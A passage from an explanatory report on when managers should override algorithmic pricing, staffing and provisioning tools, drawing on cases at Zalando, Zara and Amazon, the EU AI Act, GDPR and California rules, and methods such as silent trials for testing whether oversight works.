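| Revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Profit | Up 237% | No clear change |

The second experiment showed no clear overall change, but blocking the overrides with better predictions reduced profit. Blocking those with worse predictions seemed to increase profit, although that could be due to chance.

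Managers at Zalando know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data. But they gave each product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm set a separate price for each country. A manager who correctly judged that a boot had gone out of fashion in Germany might therefore have been wrong to discount it in Italy as well.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its quality. In the second experiment, the overrides with good and bad predictions changed prices by about the same amount. Earlier research is mixed too. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites one study in which departures from a recommendation helped only if they were small, and another in which they helped only if they were large. A large change mainly increases how much can be gained or lost. A small one, such as cutting an estimate from 40 hours to 38, can't gain much even if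 it is right, and still takes time.

The 237 per cent rise shouldn't be taken as typical. A percentage change in profit can be very large if the original profit was small, and two weeks is a short time in fashion. Blocking the discounts left more stock unsold, which the company might have to discount more heavily later. Three of the four researchers also worked at Zalando.

### Habit, distrust and incentives

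Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, used to set clearance prices by watching how quickly stock was running out. Zara then gave them software that aimed to maximise revenue and had increased it by almost 6 per cent in a trial. After the full launch in 2010, managers ignored many of the software's recommendations and often kept to their old method.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed seven clearance sales. In countries where Zara owned its shops, managers were more likely to reject a price if the stock would take longer to sell, in line with the old rule. They were also more likely to reject recommendations when they had more prices to set, so they returned to the familiar method when their workload was heavy.

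Zara still let managers override the recommendations but changed the information they saw. Displaying the expected revenue had no significant effect. When the company added a reference point to help managers judge whether the figure was good, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent. The invented firm's tool could similarly display "Choosing Ana delays two other projects by a week; most overrides cause no delay", which would give the manager more information than a fit score.

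Distrust can also lead people to reject good advice. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers react more strongly to errors when they think a forecast comes from AI rather than a traditional model, even if both perform equally well.

Incentives may be the hardest cause of a bad override to detect, because a manager can give a respectable reason for a self-interested decision. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when past data was limited or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with the company's. At the invented firm, a project manager whose bonus depends on one project has a reason to keep the best developer on it, whatever the other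 projects need.

### Amazon's warehouse managers

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were repeatedly bypassing software that assigns staff to work areas. One of the programs, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and selects workers to move to busier areas. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes those figures, saying they come from hypothetical models.

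The fullest account of the managers' reasons is in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the report. Some managers said that the software

- recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in the number of packages,
- moved people away from urgent work,
- didn't let managers reassign people who had nothing to do, and
- left packages circulating in the warehouse instead of getting them processed the first time.

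These are facts about the warehouse floor that a program could miss. Some managers had weaker reasons, such as wanting to keep extra people to protect their own area's productivity. Amazon's documents also described overstaffing and managers who hid working hours by editing time records.

One manager complained about the software, asking whether it took into account that a tall, heavy man called Henry was much better at a physically demanding task than a small woman of 67 called Henrietta. The manager was right that people differ in how well they do a job, and a tool that treats them as interchangeable will make mistakes. But the relevant fact is how well each of them has done the task, and a manager who judges them by age and size is relying on prejudice and may be wrong about both.

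In its documents, Amazon treated the overrides mainly as an obstacle. One success measure for 2026 was fewer manual staffing changes by managers, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026" from a planning document. Soon after the first test of enforcement, a manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager suspended it within minutes.

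Amazon says the report's premise is wrong. According to the company, it is testing the software at a few American sites, managers still make the final staffing decisions, and the software only gives them better information. It also says the messages came from a few managers in a feedback channel, the quotations came from an early planning document, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

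None of these accounts compares the warehouses' performance with and without the overrides, so they don't show who was right. According to one Amazon document, the company couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its proposals. This is partly true, because a company never sees what a rejected proposal would have achieved. But the car-parts retailer and Zalando found out by ignoring overrides only in a random sample, and left the decision to managers elsewhere.

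### Rules for overriding

The invented firm could adopt five rules. Each has a cost.

A manager who overrules the tool should state in one sentence the fact that the tool lacked. Writing 25 of these reasons a month, at a minute each, takes less than half an hour. But if only overrides need a reason, a busy manager may accept a bad proposal because accepting is easier. The tool should therefore also prompt for a reason for one in ten acceptances, chosen at random.

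A manager should correct the tool's facts before changing its answer. If the tool has assigned Ben to a migration during a month when he is away, entering his absence lets it replace him on the migration and on anything else it planned for him that month. A manager who only swaps Ben for Carla on the migration leaves the other mistakes in place. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes earlier research that recommends the same approach, feeding people's private information into the algorithm instead of using their own forecasts.

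Field evidence supports this. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Profitability was on average 4.92 per cent higher than with the algorithm alone. The difference in method may explain some of the contrast with the 5.77 per cent loss in the earlier experiment, but perhaps not all of it, because the merchants were also making a different kind of decision.

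Some facts, such as Ben's operation, are too private for a planning tool, so the manager should enter only the dates of Ben's absence. A manager can also manipulate the inputs, for example by marking Ana as unavailable to keep her free for a favourite project. The tool should record who changed what, and Ana should be able to see that record.

The firm might limit each manager to five small adjustments a month, meaning changes of less than 10 per cent to a project's hours. Banning them would probably be a mistake, since Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research showing that people are less averse to an algorithm if they can adjust its output slightly. The limit will block some small corrections that are right, and a manager may turn an 8 per cent change into an 11 per cent one to avoid it, so corrections based on a recorded fact shouldn't count towards it.

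**Some overrides need a second opinion.** A colleague with no stake in the result should review an override if the manager benefits from it, if it affects someone for months, or if the tool predicts a large loss. The last condition is based on Zalando, where the software's predictions helped separate good overrides from bad. The firm shouldn't block such overrides automatically, because the tool will also predict a loss when the manager has information it lacks. For example, it would predict a loss from replacing Ben because it treats him as available.

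A second opinion delays the decision, and it is worthless if the colleague giving it doesn't look at the individual case. At Zalando, a second group of managers approved or rejected discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suited their country.

**Firms should never penalise managers simply for overriding the tool.** If overriding hurts their appraisals, managers will accept proposals they know to be wrong, or hide their changes as some did at Amazon. Without this penalty, the firm loses an easy way to discourage habitual overriding, and has to read managers' reasons and look at the results instead. It can still discipline someone for falsifying time records, which is different from disagreeing with a tool.

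### Too few overrides and too many

Of the planning tool's 100 proposed assignments for the month, 80 are right, so a perfect manager would override the other 20. A manager who overrides only two lets at least 18 wrong assignments through, and one who overrides 60 replaces at least 40 that were right.

Real managers will also misjudge some proposals. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), 15 nurses used a labour ward simulation in which software recommended how to manage patients. They accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 poor ones, about 88 per cent in each case. A project manager with the same judgement would override about 27 of the planning tool's 100 proposals, made up of 18 wrong proposals and nine right ones.

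The appropriate override rate falls as the tool improves. If the tool got 95 assignments right, the same manager would override about 15 proposals, 11 of them good. A manager whose overrides were useful before an upgrade can therefore become a source of errors after it by continuing to work the same way.

A very low override rate may mean that managers are accepting proposals without checking them, fear the consequences of disagreeing, or can't see enough to judge. It can also have a good cause, such as managers entering absences before the tool makes proposals. A very high rate may mean that the tool has outdated records or the wrong goal, or that managers never gave it a chance. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an electronics company whose experts were still overriding more than 80 per cent of their inventory software's recommendations after a year.

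The override rate alone doesn't show whether the people or the software should change. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and were mostly wrong. In other cases the software was at fault. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list several studies in which developers improved an algorithm after learning why people departed from it. One of these, Sun and colleagues' *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, reports a large field experiment in warehouse operations. The reasons managers give are therefore as important as the number of overrides. ASCM, a professional association for supply chain managers, advises companies to monitor both.

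The firm should also count overrides separately for each manager and each kind of work. An overall rate that looks healthy, such as 20 per cent, could come from one manager who rejects everything and four who reject nothing. To judge how much the overrides help, the firm has to compare results, which it can do as part of its regular tests of the oversight.

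## Who answers for the decision: legal duties, named owners and records

A manager who overrules the planning tool has to write down a reason, but proposals that everyone accepted can also harm people. A developer may complain after a year of maintenance work, or a customer may find that an archive is gone. The law partly determines who must answer in such cases. It attaches far more duties to tools that assign people than to tools that change machines, and as of early December 2026, several of those duties have not yet taken effect.

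### The EU AI Act and the assignment of tasks

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, which means they are legal but carry extra duties. The list includes AI intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The same entry covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or makes decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of their work. According to Recital 57, these systems are classed as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

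These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that suppliers can follow to show that they comply. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

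A tool that gives each task to someone with the required certificate and enough free hours probably falls outside the entry under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because it relies only on neutral facts tied to the job, such as a forklift permit. A tool that ranks developers by how quickly they finished earlier tasks probably falls inside it. The examples on the Commission's help page include a law firm's system that distributes clients' cases according to lawyers' turnaround times, billed hours and responsiveness to emails.

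The draft's reasoning fits software teams well. Complex or visible assignments can lead to advancement, while constant repetitive work, such as maintenance, can rule out a developer's promotion.

The invented firm's planning tool is a mixture of the two, because it scores people on past ratings as well as on skill and availability. Performance ratings count as individual behaviour under the draft, so they alone probably make the tool high-risk. Splitting it into one module that rates people and another that assigns work wouldn't change that, since the draft treats linked parts as a single system. Removing the ratings might, but only if the skill scores are based on certificates and similar facts, because a skill score that the tool infers from someone's past output is also a performance rating.

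Giving a manager the final choice doesn't change the classification either. Under the draft, a supplier can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to be involved. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the classification depends on whether the output materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* points out that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, for example by automatically evaluating their work performance or reliability. The speed scorer profiles people in this way, so the exemption doesn't apply to it.

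### Where lawyers disagree

The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. Law firms give different advice on whether tools used in hiring, firing and managing staff are high-risk. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* answers that they generally aren't, though the position isn't always clear-cut. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the Commission reads the employment category broadly.

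It is unclear whether the draft classes tools that assign small tasks as high-risk. The draft covers any individual task allocation based on behaviour. On that reading, a tool that uses past speed to assign two-day bug fixes is high-risk, even though no single fix affects anyone's career. Faegre Drinker reads the draft as leaving out routine tools with little impact. The draft does exclude everyday operational decisions from "terms of work", but it treats task allocation separately.

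Skill levels are another case that the draft's examples don't settle. A database certificate is a neutral fact, but many staffing tools store only a manager's rating of someone's database skill, which is an opinion about a person.

It may also be unclear whether a tool counts as AI. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. A spreadsheet that ranks developers by average speed could therefore do the same harm as the speed scorer without triggering any of the Act's duties.

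A firm that uses a tool like the speed scorer should plan for the stricter reading, because it ought to carry out most of the duties anyway. For the matcher, it can keep a one-page note of the criteria and check it whenever the supplier updates the tool.

### What the supplier and the employer must do

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the supplier that develops the tool, and the deployer, here the firm that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments on biased advice suggest that awareness alone does little.

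The deployer's duties are lighter. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, mentions only informing workers and ensuring human oversight. Article 26 goes somewhat further. The employer must

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the tool works,
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,
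- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative,
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months,
- tell workers and their representatives before using the tool at work, and
- tell people if the tool makes or helps to make decisions about them.

The firm can also become a provider by accident, for example if a project manager pastes 60 staff profiles into a general chatbot and asks who works fastest. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the user determines the purpose of such tools, so a user with a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. These include managing risks, documenting the system and assessing whether it complies, which is far too much work for a firm of 60. The firm should therefore forbid managers from using general chatbots to rank staff.

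Checking on managers can raise the same problem, because the Act covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers, and managers are workers too. An AI system that scored each manager's overrides would probably be high-risk. A person could count the overrides in a spreadsheet instead.

### Data protection and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

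Assigning someone to a two-day bug fix is probably too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but a six-month placement might not be. The article doesn't apply if a manager genuinely makes the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied so heavily on it. By analogy, a ranking that managers nearly always follow could count as the decision, even if a manager approves each assignment.

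Other parts of the GDPR apply to both the matcher and the scorer, whether a person or the tool makes the decision. Staff can see the data the firm holds about them and have mistakes corrected. If Carla's profile leaves out last month's database course, she has a right to have it added.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, told colleagues before a seminar that he doubts whether people should have a right to a human decision at all (Adams-Prassl, 2025). The evidence on human judgement gives some grounds for this doubt. A right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a good one, and the Alibaba warehouse workers thought assignments were fairer when they believed an algorithm had made them. A developer may benefit more from a right to be given reasons and have mistakes corrected than from a right to a human decision.

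The Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms. Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Greek news site iefimerida reported on 6 November that Greece was still consulting on its bill.

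This matters to IT projects that find freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes how search rankings and ratings affect who gets offers, and asks whether workers will learn enough about these decisions to challenge them. The duties fall mainly on the marketplace rather than its customers, and they don't benefit the invented firm's own employees.

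### The planned Quality Jobs Act

Employees may soon get similar protection. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or evaluates workers (*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, the main demand was human oversight of every decision that such systems take or support. That requirement would cover both the matcher and the scorer.

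The European Commission held a second consultation with unions and employers from July to September 2026 (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Pape reports that the European unions want a rule that keeps humans in control, while the employers' group BusinessEurope warns against excessive regulation.

The Commission is due to present its proposal on 15 December. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one leaked draft would require governments to ensure that employers use algorithmic management proportionately. The draft described in Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) would ban dismissal by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm. The text may change before the Commission adopts it, and Parliament and the member states would then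 have to agree on it. A firm therefore shouldn't buy or drop a tool based on these leaks.

Aloisi and De Stefano, both labour lawyers, want a new law because a system can comply with the GDPR, which protects data rather than working conditions, and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They also argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers at three German firms improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are a small sample, but asking developers which criteria the planning tool should use takes little more than one meeting.

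### California and Colorado

California's privacy rules impose duties on businesses that make significant decisions using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. These decisions include allocating or assigning work. Businesses will have to notify workers beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology and, in some cases, let workers opt out. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* states that compliance becomes mandatory in January 2027.

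A tool stays outside these rules if a person is really involved in the decision. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A manager at the invented firm who opens three profiles, asks the developer about other commitments and can choose someone else would probably meet all three requirements. A manager who accepts the top name in five seconds fails the second. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, points out that businesses can use these technologies in ways that fall outside the definition, and so avoid the paperwork. That gives them a reason to involve a competent person, but also a reason to claim that a manager analysed a recommendation when they only clicked hurriedly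 to accept it.

The rules also apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million (the 2026 threshold) or trade heavily in personal data. A services firm with 60 staff is probably below that revenue, though many of its customers won't be.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) covers another California law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output first. The law would matter to the invented firm if a low speed score led to a warning.

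SmarterArticles asks what a human decision means when the person checks the tool's conclusion against the tool's own numbers. It cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that a system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. A manager's check is worth more if the manager has to find at least one fact outside the tool, such as why the work was late.

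In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, including those about employment. In 2025 it postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Legislators have repeatedly reopened the law, so a firm with staff in Colorado should check the text in force.

For the two example tools, the duties probably come out like this:

| Rules | Certificate matcher | Speed scorer |
|---|---|---|
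| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties | High-risk duties, even if a manager decides |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if no person really decides and the effect is significant | The same |
| Rest of the GDPR | Applies | Applies |
| Platform Work Directive | Applies only to labour platforms | The same |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Apply if no qualified person analyses the result | The same |

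Only the AI Act treats the two tools differently, because its classification depends on what a tool measures. Whether Article 22 and California's rules apply depends on who makes the decision. Careful review by a manager can therefore take the speed scorer outside California's rules, but it would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Servers, storage and cloud accounts

Provisioning mostly falls outside these rules, because resizing a server doesn't assign work to people or evaluate them. The AI Act has a high-risk category for critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres, but the draft guidelines define it narrowly. The AI has to directly protect people or property from physical harm, and a government has to have identified the operator as critical. A system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre can qualify, but systems that manage trouble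 tickets or predict network load don't.

Other laws apply to the change itself, whether an agent or an engineer makes it:

- **Finance.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems. Under its detailed rules, the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out.
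- **Cybersecurity.** The NIS2 Directive covers many companies that run IT systems for other businesses, generally from 50 staff upwards. Their directors have to approve and oversee the security measures, and they must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.
- **Personal data.** Under the GDPR, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach. The company responsible for the data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the people concerned are unlikely to be at risk.

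With 60 staff, the invented firm is just large enough to fall under NIS2 if it manages customers' systems in the EU. If one of those customers is a bank, the bank stays fully responsible under the finance rules and will normally pass the requirements on to the firm by contract. Under those requirements, an engineer who asks the provisioning agent to change the bank's servers couldn't also approve the change. The bank might accept blanket approval for routine changes, such as adding copies of a service during a surge, but its compliance staff would have to decide that.

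The 72-hour limit also affects how the agent should report. If the agent deletes a customer's orders on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, the firm has to tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer has to tell the regulator. Both need to know what the agent deleted and when, which is another reason to log its actions under its own identity.

### Amazon's "accountability end to end"

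The law puts duties on companies, but people inside them have to carry those duties out. Amazon, whose security vice-president Eric Brandwine criticised routine approval, favours what it calls "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity and a person is responsible for what it does.

At the invented firm, a register would link the provisioning agent's identity to a named owner, such as the head of the platform team. If the agent deletes the wrong archive, the owner has to explain why it had access to that archive. The owner also answers for the 970 monthly changes that no person approves. Having to answer for a bad deletion gives the owner a good reason to keep the agent's credentials narrow.

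### The moral crumple zone

The main objection is that someone who had little control can be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

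One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, which many accounts treated as the full explanation. Elish argues that years of automation had also left the crew with little practice for the moment when they had to take over.

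An engineer who approves changes is in a similar position. Even at the assumed detection rate of 0.7, whoever reviews the invented firm's 30 riskiest changes misses about two harmful ones a month. If the firm disciplined the engineer for every miss, it would be punishing good work. The engineer would learn to refuse anything unfamiliar, and the firm still wouldn't know why the agent keeps proposing harmful changes. Amazon called the Cost Explorer outage "user error", which likewise doesn't explain who gave the user such broad permissions.

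Naming an owner doesn't solve this by itself, since an owner without control is only a crumple zone with a job title. But Elish's objection is to blame without control, so it doesn't count against ownership that comes with real powers. The owner of an agent needs to be able to

- switch it off without asking permission,
- narrow its credentials and limits,
- refuse to let it do a new kind of work, and
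- spend paid time on checking it.

If a director overrules the owner on any of these, the director should answer for the result. For example, if the head of the platform team asks for a 30-day delay on deletions and the director refuses to save on storage costs, the director is responsible for the next permanent loss.

### What project managers' own standards require

The Project Management Institute (PMI), the largest professional association for project managers, publishes the *PMBOK Guide*, the field's best-known standard. The eighth edition (2025) includes "be an accountable leader" among its six principles and has an appendix on AI. PMI's code of ethics defines responsibility as the duty to "take ownership for the decisions we make or fail to make". So a project manager who follows the code can't defend a bad staff assignment by pointing to the tool's score.

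This is right for staffing decisions, where the manager chooses. It is less helpful when the agent resizes a server overnight within limits that somebody else set. The project manager may be accountable for the whole project but unable to see or change the agent's credentials. A general principle of accountability therefore needs a more detailed division of duties to supplement it.

### Dividing the duties

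The EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models offers an example of how to divide responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to a firm that only uses AI tools, but separating these responsibilities is still useful there, because someone who owns a risk is badly placed to judge whether they manage it well.

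At the invented firm, a director can oversee the risks and a colleague from another team can provide the assurance. The rest of the work fits on a page:

| | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Decides on staffing proposals; corrects the facts behind them; asks the people affected; tells the platform team which systems a project can't do without | Placing someone without asking about other commitments |
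| Platform team | Sets the agent's credentials, quotas, locks and backups; reviews risky changes; restores service after a mistake | An agent that can reach data it doesn't need |
| Tool owner, one named person for each tool | Keeps the list of permitted uses and degrees of autonomy; approves the weights; informs staff; handles complaints; switches the tool off if necessary | A weight that nobody can explain, or a use that nobody approved |
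| Supplier | Documents what the tool measures and where it fails; provides logs; announces changes in advance; repairs faults | An update that changes the ranking without warning |

Several parties can be responsible for a single failure. Suppose the supplier updates the planning tool to give more weight to past speed but doesn't mention the change, and for three months the most careful developers get mainly maintenance jobs. The supplier answers for not disclosing the change, and the tool owner for not comparing the rankings before and after the update. The project managers answer for not asking why the same people kept getting the same work.

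The developers should be able to complain to one person, the tool owner, who can then pursue the others responsible. As Aloisi and De Stefano argue, employers should stay responsible when a vendor supplies the software, and vendors should also be accountable for flawed systems. An employee has no contract with the vendor and usually can't see how the tool works.

The firm can recover its own losses from a supplier mainly through the contract. New EU rules on product liability cover software from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals. The contract should therefore require advance notice of any change to the ranking, access to the logs for as long as the firm needs them, and help explaining a disputed result. A small customer may not get all of this from a large supplier. If it can't get notice of changes, it can rerun ten old assignments each month to see whether the ranking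 has changed.

### What a decision record should contain

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody can reconstruct a decision. With a few more fields, the approval records that Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed would work for staffing as well:

| Field | Replacing Ben on a migration | Deleting an old archive |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ben first, Carla second | Delete one storage volume |
| Tool, version and settings | Planning tool, with the weights set in April | Provisioning agent, with the saved plan |
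| Degree of autonomy | Advise | Act after approval |
| Facts shown | Skill records, ratings, booked hours | Last read 14 months ago; backup tested yesterday |
| Decision and time | Carla, Thursday 10:20 | Approved, Thursday 14:05 |
| Who decided | The project manager | Two engineers on the platform team |
| Who owns the tool | The head of staffing | The head of the platform team |
| People asked | Carla and the technical lead | The customer |
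| Reason | Ben is away for a month from week three | No program or contract needs the data |
| How to reverse it | Hand over to Ana within two weeks | Recover the volume within 30 days |
| Result, added later | Finished four days late | No complaint after 30 days |

Software can fill in the first four fields and the time, so the manager or engineer mainly adds the people asked and the reason. The result field is the easiest to forget and should come with a reminder, because without a recorded result the firm can't tell whether its overrides help.

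Like the planning tool, the record should hold only the dates of Ben's absence. Ben, Carla and Ana should be able to read and correct what it contains about them.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for staffing decisions. A developer may need a year to notice that the tool keeps assigning them maintenance work, and by then half the evidence would be gone. But the GDPR doesn't allow the firm to keep personal data indefinitely just in case. Keeping the logs for two years would cover most late complaints, and the firm could then delete the names and keep the totals. It should check the national deadlines for discrimination claims before deleting the names. Records of cloud changes contain less personal data, and the firm can keep them for as long as the backups and contracts they refer to.

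The firm also has to decide whether to record how long each reviewer spends on a proposal. A time of eight seconds is good evidence that the reviewer did not analyse it, which matters under California's test. But timing reviewers is also surveillance, and those who know about it can leave the page open to make their reviews look longer. Recording times only for deletions, access to customer data and long placements would limit the surveillance to the decisions where a careless approval does the most harm.

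## Testing whether the oversight works and changing the autonomy

The invented firm has so far assumed, for example, that the planning tool gets 80 of 100 assignments right and that engineers catch 70 per cent of harmful changes. It can learn from its decision records how each choice turned out, but it has to run tests to learn what a different choice would have achieved.

### Running the tool silently

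Some hospitals test an AI system on current cases while hiding its output from staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an example from Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists couldn't see what the system had flagged, so it couldn't influence them. The evaluators compared the results afterwards.

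The invented firm could do the same for a month. The planning tool would make its 100 proposals, managers would assign staff without seeing them, and a colleague would compare the proposals with the managers' assignments. The comparison would show how often the tool lacks data or picks someone who is on leave. The provisioning agent would get read-only credentials and write plans that nobody applies.

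A silent test can't show how managers will behave once they see the proposals. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends following it with a study of how clinicians use the tool, then a randomised trial, then monitoring after launch. Medicine has no formal guidelines for silent tests, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers run them in very different ways. Before starting, the firm should at least write down how long the test will last and what result would make it reject the tool.

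### Comparing people, the tool and both

The next test compares people alone, the tool alone, and people with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial that shows why the tool should also be tested alone. Doctors scored 74 per cent on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Without that last result, a hospital might have concluded that the model was little better at diagnosis than its doctors.

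Real decisions are harder to score than written cases because nobody sees the result of the rejected option. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of a Wisconsin court where a judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose which cases came with a recommendation from a risk-scoring tool.

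When the judge demanded bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. But because the researchers assigned cases at random, the share of people who would have behaved well was about the same in both groups. That unknown share cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one group's error rate from the other's, so they could estimate the difference without knowing either rate. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded bail from more people who didn't need it.

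At the invented firm, the provisioning agent can resize test servers on its own. Staffing decisions need a person's consent under the firm's rules, so the test can record the tool's choice but not carry it out. Two experienced colleagues can judge the tool's choice and the manager's without knowing which is which. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a real result, but no developer gets a bad assignment for the sake of the test.

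The firm should randomise whole projects rather than single tasks where it can, because assignments draw on the same people. If a manager working alone assigns Ana to one project, she is no longer available to a project in another arm of the trial.

The firm should choose its outcomes before the test starts:

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Rework | Hours spent redoing work that the team had marked complete |
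| Delay | Days between the planned and actual finish |
| Waste | Reserved computing capacity and staff hours that nobody used |
| Incidents | Failures that customers noticed, and how long they lasted |
| Fairness | Sought-after jobs per qualified developer, using a list that the developers wrote |

The firm has to choose one of these five outcomes as the main one. If it compares the combined arm with each of the other two on all five, it makes ten comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

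Review time belongs in the comparison too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. With 1,000 changes a month and ten minutes per review, the first system would require 16 more hours of the firm's time each month.

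A small firm will struggle to get a clear result quickly. Suppose managers with the tool get 75 per cent of assignments right and the tool alone gets 80 per cent right. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the firm needs about 1,100 assignments in each group, which would take almost three years. It can save time by judging the managers' answer and the tool's answer to the same assignment. If exactly one of the two is right in 15 per cent of cases, about 470 assignments are enough, which would take five months.

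### Why speed, acceptance and confidence mislead

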